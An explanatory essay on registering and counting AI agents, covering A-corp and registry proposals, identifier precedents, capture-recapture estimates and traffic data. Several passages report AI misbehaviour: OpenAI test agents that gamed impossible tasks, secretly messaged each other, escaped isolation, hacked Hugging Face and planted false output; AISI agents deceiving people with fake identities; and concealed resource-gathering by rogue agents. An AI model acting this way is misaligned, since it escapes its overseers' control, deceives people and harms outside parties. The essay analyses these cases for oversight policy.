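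Arbel and colleagues expect strong demand for A-corps, because customers prefer to deal with someone they can sue. They still think voluntary registration would fail, for four reasons. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and so had no chance to insist that it be registered. Some agents will present false credentials. In illegal trades, both sides prefer to stay anonymous. And many honest businesses would rather not check whether an agent is registered, because checks cost money and a business that doesn't know about a problem is harder to blame for it.

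Their solution would require agents that take economically significant actions to belong to a registered A-corp, and businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. People acting for themselves would face no new checks, and a shop would see the A-corp's credential but not normally its owner's name. A lighter version would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. In their June 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues ask for mandatory registration in such high-stakes areas.

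The post also criticises a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress on 29 May. The bill would allow companies run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to state in its charter that it is run this way, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and pay for harm that its agents cause. But the bill includes no registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim would have a right to compensation but no reliable way to find out which company's agent was responsible.

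The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personality would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. He also asked what a court could do to an agent that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. President Javier Milei replied that bankruptcy or the loss of assets could deter an agent that values its survival or resources, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. Arbel and colleagues' case for penalising agents similarly works only if an agent needs money or computing power to reach its goals.

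That is plausible for an agent that manages a warehouse for years and needs money to buy stock. It doesn't work for a helper agent that runs for six minutes, but Arbel and colleagues would answer that the warehouse agent has reason to supervise its helpers, because the company pays for their mistakes.

A more troubling objection is that an agent might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to act against people's interests. An A-corp would make those resources easier to gather. Arbel and colleagues reply that a court could at least confiscate resources held by an A-corp, and that agents with a legal way to earn money would gain less from hiding. But a court can confiscate assets only after someone notices a problem, and an agent planning to misbehave could move them before then.

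Critics also fear that successful A-corps would gradually take over much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that AI will earn large profits in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They rely on voters to keep control through ordinary politics. Taxation is a fair answer about who gets the money, but a company that controlled much of the economy could also influence the politicians who set its taxes.

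Delaware plans a smaller experiment, described in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). An AI agent would manage an "artificial intelligence company" day to day. One person or organisation would own the company and keep enough capital in it to meet its obligations. The company would have to keep a log of its activities. The owner wouldn't be liable for its debts unless they failed to provide enough capital, committed fraud or deliberately broke the law.

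These companies could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under special rules. A committee would decide which companies to admit, and each one would have to tell anyone it dealt with that it was part of the trial. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. The trial excludes banking and would end after 30 months. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would sit on the committee, while John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership, so neither is a neutral judge of the idea.

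The committee would know how many companies it had admitted. If it also required the activity logs to record when each instance started and stopped, the trial could show how many agents work behind one legal entity. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez don't mention such a requirement, but it would be easy to add while the number of companies was small.

### A human the law can reach

Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center argues that agents don't need legal personality. Her paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, points out that for two thousand years the law has recognised non-human persons, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each had human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace, but an AI agent can act without anyone in that role.

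Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability on three situations: the same firm builds and deploys the agent, the developer and deployer are separate but known, and nobody can identify either of them. All five fail in the third situation because there is no one to hold responsible. Calling the agent a legal person would put a name on the court papers, but it wouldn't provide a representative, any money or a way to stop the agent.

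She instead proposes six layers of rules: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. They are based on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies, and would let officials find a responsible human, make that person pay and stop the activity. The traceability layer could include start and end times, so this plan could accommodate a count of running agents more easily than the A-corp could.

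A-corps also have human owners on record, so the disagreement with Arbel and colleagues is mainly about whether penalties can influence the agent itself. In Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), Rajagopalan says that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". Agents that respond to the loss of resources would be evidence against her, but a registry can be set up before that question is settled, because both plans need a record of the humans involved.

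Neither plan deals easily with an agent that has no reachable human. The same Marginal Revolution post introduces an essay by Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson on such "untethered" agents. The owner may have died or disappeared, live in North Korea, or hide behind a shell company with no money. Cowen and Pearson consider requiring these agents to hold a certain amount of capital. The economist James Broughel points out that this assumes the agents want something from the legitimate economy. He also argues for judging such rules by whether they improve behaviour at the margin, since some offenders will always get through.

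Broughel's standard works better for tracing agents than for counting them. If the share of agents registered rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the number of registered agents will grow by 40 per cent even if the total number of agents stays the same. Someone who doesn't know those percentages could mistake this for growth in the number of agents.

### Codes for traders and numbers for drones

Two existing schemes show how the levers work. The legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that GLEIF oversees, spread quickly once companies needed it to trade. From 3 January 2018, EU rules required investment firms to obtain a client company's code before making any trade they had to report, a requirement known in the industry as "no LEI, no trade". The number of codes worldwide roughly doubled during 2017, to nearly a million.

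Regulators didn't have to pursue each company, because brokers would refuse orders from any company without a code. Many clients were still late. In December 2017 the EU's markets regulator let firms trade for clients without a code for six months, provided that the firms first collected the documents to apply for one. A rule requiring agents to be registered before they get access would probably need a similar transition, or it would shut out honest users who hadn't heard of it.

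The codes also show that people often do only what a rule requires. Owners are supposed to renew a code every year, but many let it lapse. EU trade reporting generally accepts a client's lapsed code, so a company that already has one has little reason to pay to renew it. An agent registry that checked for an identifier but not for a recent renewal would fill up with outdated entries in the same way.

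Drones are a closer comparison because people can buy them cheaply and use them anonymously. In December 2015 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, began requiring hobbyists to register if they flew drones weighing more than 250 grams. Registration cost five dollars, which the FAA refunded during the first month. Nearly 300,000 owners signed up in 30 days. In 2017 a court ruled that the FAA had no power to make hobbyists register, but Congress restored the requirement later that year.

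The 300,000 figure was a count of owners. A hobbyist receives one registration number for all their drones, so the FAA has to estimate how many drones hobbyists own. A business must register each drone separately. The compliance rate can't be calculated from the number of registrations either, because nobody has a list of the owners who didn't register.

A later rule, Remote ID, comes closer to counting the drones in use. Most drones that need registration must now broadcast an identifier and their position while they fly. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, so an official with enough receivers could count the drones in the air over a city. The FAA delayed enforcement by six months, until March 2024, partly because add-on transmitters were hard to find. Manufacturers must build the transmitter into most new drones, so many owners comply without doing anything.

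This suggests that agent software should register each instance automatically and for free, and that services should request the identifier when the agent acts. Deployers could register instances through the software that already starts their agents. People who run their own agents could use the service that Chan and colleagues suggest, which is modelled on Let's Encrypt.

Both precedents are less helpful for agents, because agents can be copied. A company can't make a thousand copies of itself in a second, and GLEIF's issuers can check each applicant against an official register. If an identifier cost $50, a deployer that started 2 million instances a day would owe $100 million daily. An agent registry would have to issue identifiers for almost nothing, which would remove the main obstacle to registering agents that don't exist.

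An official can also see or hear a drone and check whether any broadcast signal matches it, but an agent without an identifier may look like an ordinary customer. Disabling a drone's transmitter affects only that drone, but a programmer who removes the registration step from an open-source agent can publish the altered version. Everyone who downloads it will run unregistered agents, perhaps without knowing it.

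## Finding agents that are not registered

Getting a fuller count requires finding out why particular agents are missing, because a remedy that works for some may do nothing for the rest. For example, a free sign-up service might attract a hobbyist who has never heard of the registry, but it won't attract a fraudster.

### Why agents are missing

Agents that people run themselves on open-weight models have no deployer to register them. Most of these people have nothing to hide, so automatic registration would cover many of their agents. These agents may soon be powerful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open-source models will soon have hacking abilities comparable to those of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

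Other agents work through a person's ordinary browser session. If Maria logs in to her bank and lets an agent take over, the bank may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as when she clicks for herself, and Loosemore warns that it may be unable to tell the difference. Some agents in cloud browsers already sign their requests, and browser makers could try to extend this to agents on people's own computers. Chan and colleagues suggest using CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from software. A visitor who failed would have to show an agent's identifier or accept limits, while an agent with an identifier could skip the test. They saw this as an interim measure because software was getting better at passing the tests.

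An agent with a copied or borrowed identifier doesn't add to the count. Chan and colleagues think many owners would hesitate to lend an identifier because the borrower could do lasting damage to the identifier's reputation. An agent can also imitate a name. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and created an account that seemed to belong to its administrator, but with one Cyrillic letter in the name instead of a Latin one. Checking a cryptographic key instead of a name would prevent this. If a copied key is used in two places at once, the registry keeper could warn every service that accepts it.

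Developers also run agents in their own tests, and these agents can affect outsiders even though no customer uses them. Moody reports that agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, notes that Anthropic's models also broke into outside companies during security tests. The law can address this, since a government can require a known organisation to keep a list of the agents it runs internally.

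An agent may also have no human in charge. Hadfield and colleagues worry that such agents might run themselves on poorly monitored computers to avoid detection. There would then be nobody to register them or to fine for failing to. Masnick describes a ruling from early August 2026 in which a US appeals court held that, under the federal hacking law, a person does the "accessing", not an agent. He adds that the hard part is working out which person. When there is nobody to find, cutting off the money and computers the agent needs would be more useful. Hadfield and colleagues suggest procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

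### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass.

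The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators worked for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The true numbers may be slightly higher because the investigators' data was missing a small fraction of the activity.

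Hugging Face could see what the agents did, but not how many there were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events and a "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes. A later company timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions and attributes them to "the agent", in the singular. Someone counting agents from Hugging Face's records could easily have counted one instead of 700.

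OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. An internal team saw such messages in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled later alerts didn't realise how significant they were. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the affected system offline, but the tests resumed two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

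Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and about ten weeks after the first message.

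OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the agents by comparing evidence. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. Hugging Face alone hadn't been able to tell whether the attacker was using a commercial or an open-weight model.

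A registry limited to released products would have omitted these agents. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Even the Sol copies ran without the safeguards that customers get, so an entry for the product wouldn't have described them accurately. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

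The breach also shows a weakness in requiring an entry only when an agent gains the power to act outside its sandbox. These agents gained that power without OpenAI's permission, so nobody would have opened an entry for them. A developer could instead list every test instance of its most capable models as soon as the instance starts, and report only totals to a regulator. The software that launches the agents should write this list, because agents can interfere with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had planted false output in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, though always on a small scale.

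Such a list could have made the clean-up more reliable, though it wouldn't have prevented the break-in. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the prototype's family of models. Six days later, they shut down another version they had since discovered.

### Estimating the gap from two lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If 60 per cent do, they infer that they marked about 60 per cent of all the fish.

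A registry keeper could do the same with agents. Suppose the registry lists 8,000 agents active in online travel. Airlines and hotels independently identify 1,000 agents, and 600 of these are on the registry.

8,000 × 1,000 ÷ 600 ≈ 13,300 agents

The registry therefore covers about 60 per cent of the agents, and some 5,300 are unregistered. The airlines and hotels have found 400 of those, leaving about 4,900 on neither list. Because the 1,000 agents are a sample, chance alone could put the estimated total between about 12,700 and 14,000.

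The services must find their 1,000 agents without using the registry. They could investigate a random sample of customer accounts, work out which ones agents are using, and only then ask for identifiers. If they investigated mainly suspicious visitors, they would find too few registered agents, and the estimate would be too high. With 200 matches instead of 600, it would rise to 40,000. Both lists must also cover the same period, since an agent that runs for six minutes could appear on one list and stop running before anyone compiled the other.

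The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because some agents are missing from both lists for the same reason. For example, an agent that works through its owner's browser may never register, and an airline may mistake it for a person. If 6,700 such agents were running, the true total would be 20,000, but the estimate would still be 13,300 because none of them would appear on either list. OpenAI's test agents would also have been missing from both lists, at least until they reached the internet.

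Many agents are merely harder to find, not invisible. If self-run agents are less likely than others to register and also less likely to attract a service's attention, estimating each group separately gives a better answer. This table divides the same invented figures into two groups:

| Agents | On the registry | Found by services | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by deployers | 7,800 | 650 | 590 | 8,600 |
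| Self-run | 200 | 350 | 10 | 7,000 |
| Both groups in one calculation | 8,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 13,300 |

The separate estimates add up to 15,600, which is 2,300 more than the single calculation gives. But the estimate for self-run agents is based on only ten matches, so the real number of these agents could easily be 4,000 or 14,000.

Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many people inject drugs, who also have reasons to stay off official lists. They often compare three or more lists to see whether two of them tend to miss the same people. Cloud companies could supply a third list for agents on rented servers. But even with more lists, the method cannot count agents that have no chance of appearing on any of them. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, provided the services sample fairly and match identifiers correctly.

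### Traffic figures

The most widely quoted figures on agents measure web traffic. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20 per cent of the web, counts HTTP requests, the messages that a browser or other program sends to fetch a page or file. In June 2026, bots made 57.5 per cent of these requests and people made the rest, according to HotHardware's *AI Bots Are Now Dominating Internet Traffic Over Humans*.

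Most bots are not agents in the sense that a registry needs. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's own account by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, presents the milestone as a threshold for "agent traffic", although the count includes every kind of automated request. Its other figures show that much of this traffic has nothing to do with agents. Of the requests from crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, 52 per cent were for training AI models in June, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025. Another 36 per cent came from crawlers that combine training with search and agent use. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, a podcast panel raises similar doubts about what the bot figures mean.

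Agent traffic is growing quickly from a low base. The cybersecurity company HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851 per cent in a year (Fortune, 2026). Training crawlers still made up 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same research, describes agents' share of the total as tiny. Hadfield and colleagues cite Cloudflare for a much smaller rise in agent requests, of more than 1,700 per cent. The two companies watch different websites and may define an agent differently, so neither figure reliably measures growth across the whole web.

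Even a perfect count of agents' requests wouldn't give the number of agents, because some agents make far more requests than others. One agent comparing hotels might make 2,000 requests in an hour, while another might make 20 to book a single room. If a travel site received a million requests from agents in that hour, they could have come from 500 agents or from 50,000. The million may also leave out requests from agents that work inside a person's browser, because the site could have counted those as requests from people.

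Other signs of AI use are just as hard to convert into a number of agents. Loosemore reports that visits to US shops through links from AI services grew 4,700 per cent in the year to July 2025, but most came from people using AI to research products. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose 400 per cent after a company launched an AI platform for filing them, but these also came from people using AI rather than from agents acting alone.

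Traffic figures are still useful for choosing where to look. If agents' requests to travel sites triple while the number of registered travel agents stays level, either each agent is doing more or many new agents haven't registered. A registry keeper could then repeat the two-list estimate for that sector.

### Whether partial coverage is worthwhile

Critics say that honest owners will register and dangerous ones won't, so a registry burdens the wrong people. ai-monitor's *Gesetzliche Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-Agenten* (2026), a German blog post in favour of compulsory labels for agents, concedes that malicious actors won't comply. It suggests that platforms also look for undeclared agents by their behaviour, such as how fast they click. A partial registry could also falsely reassure people. A regulator who saw 8,000 well-behaved registered agents might assume that the other 5,300, which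 were unregistered, behaved much the same.

The critics' argument is strong for fraudsters but weaker for the incidents of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of the world's best-known AI companies, and a government could find Anthropic and AISI just as easily. A duty to record internal tests would have applied to all three organizations, even if criminals ignored it.

Defenders also argue that registration makes unregistered agents stand out. Suppose 100 of the 13,300 travel agents are fraudulent and none of those 100 registers. An investigator who checked agents at random would find one fraudulent agent in every 133. Checking only unregistered agents would improve this to one in 53. If 95 per cent of all agents registered, only about 670 would be left to check, and roughly one in seven of those would be fraudulent. The benefit is therefore modest at first and grows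 quickly as coverage approaches 100 per cent.

This works only if the investigator can tell unregistered agents from people. A travel site with a million human customers can't easily pick out 5,300 agents that look like ordinary visitors. Many agents will also be unregistered for good reasons. When Hugging Face was attacked, it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material. It then used agents running an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. A rule that treated every self-run agent as suspicious would have slowed Hugging Face's investigation.

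The better argument for a registry that covers only some agents is that services can limit what unidentified agents do without knowing who runs them. Chan and colleagues note that a fraudster could avoid identifiers by running scam-call agents without a deployer, but a telephone service could then refuse to connect those agents.

To deal with agents that pass as people, Loosemore's "Know Your Agent" briefing recommends that services limit consequential actions with spending caps and fresh confirmations, whether or not an agent identifies itself. Services should treat a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a human is using it. They should also send a receipt for each action so that the owner can challenge mistakes.

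If an agent in Maria's browser tries to move $5,000 to a new account, her bank can hold the payment and ask her to confirm it on her phone. The bank doesn't need to know whether she or the agent clicked the button. This protects her from both a hijacked agent and a thief with her password, unless she has also let the agent control her phone.

These limits would reduce the harm from unregistered agents even if the registry never covered more than 60 per cent of agents. They wouldn't make the count more complete, because a bank that applies the same checks to everyone doesn't need to find out which customers are agents.
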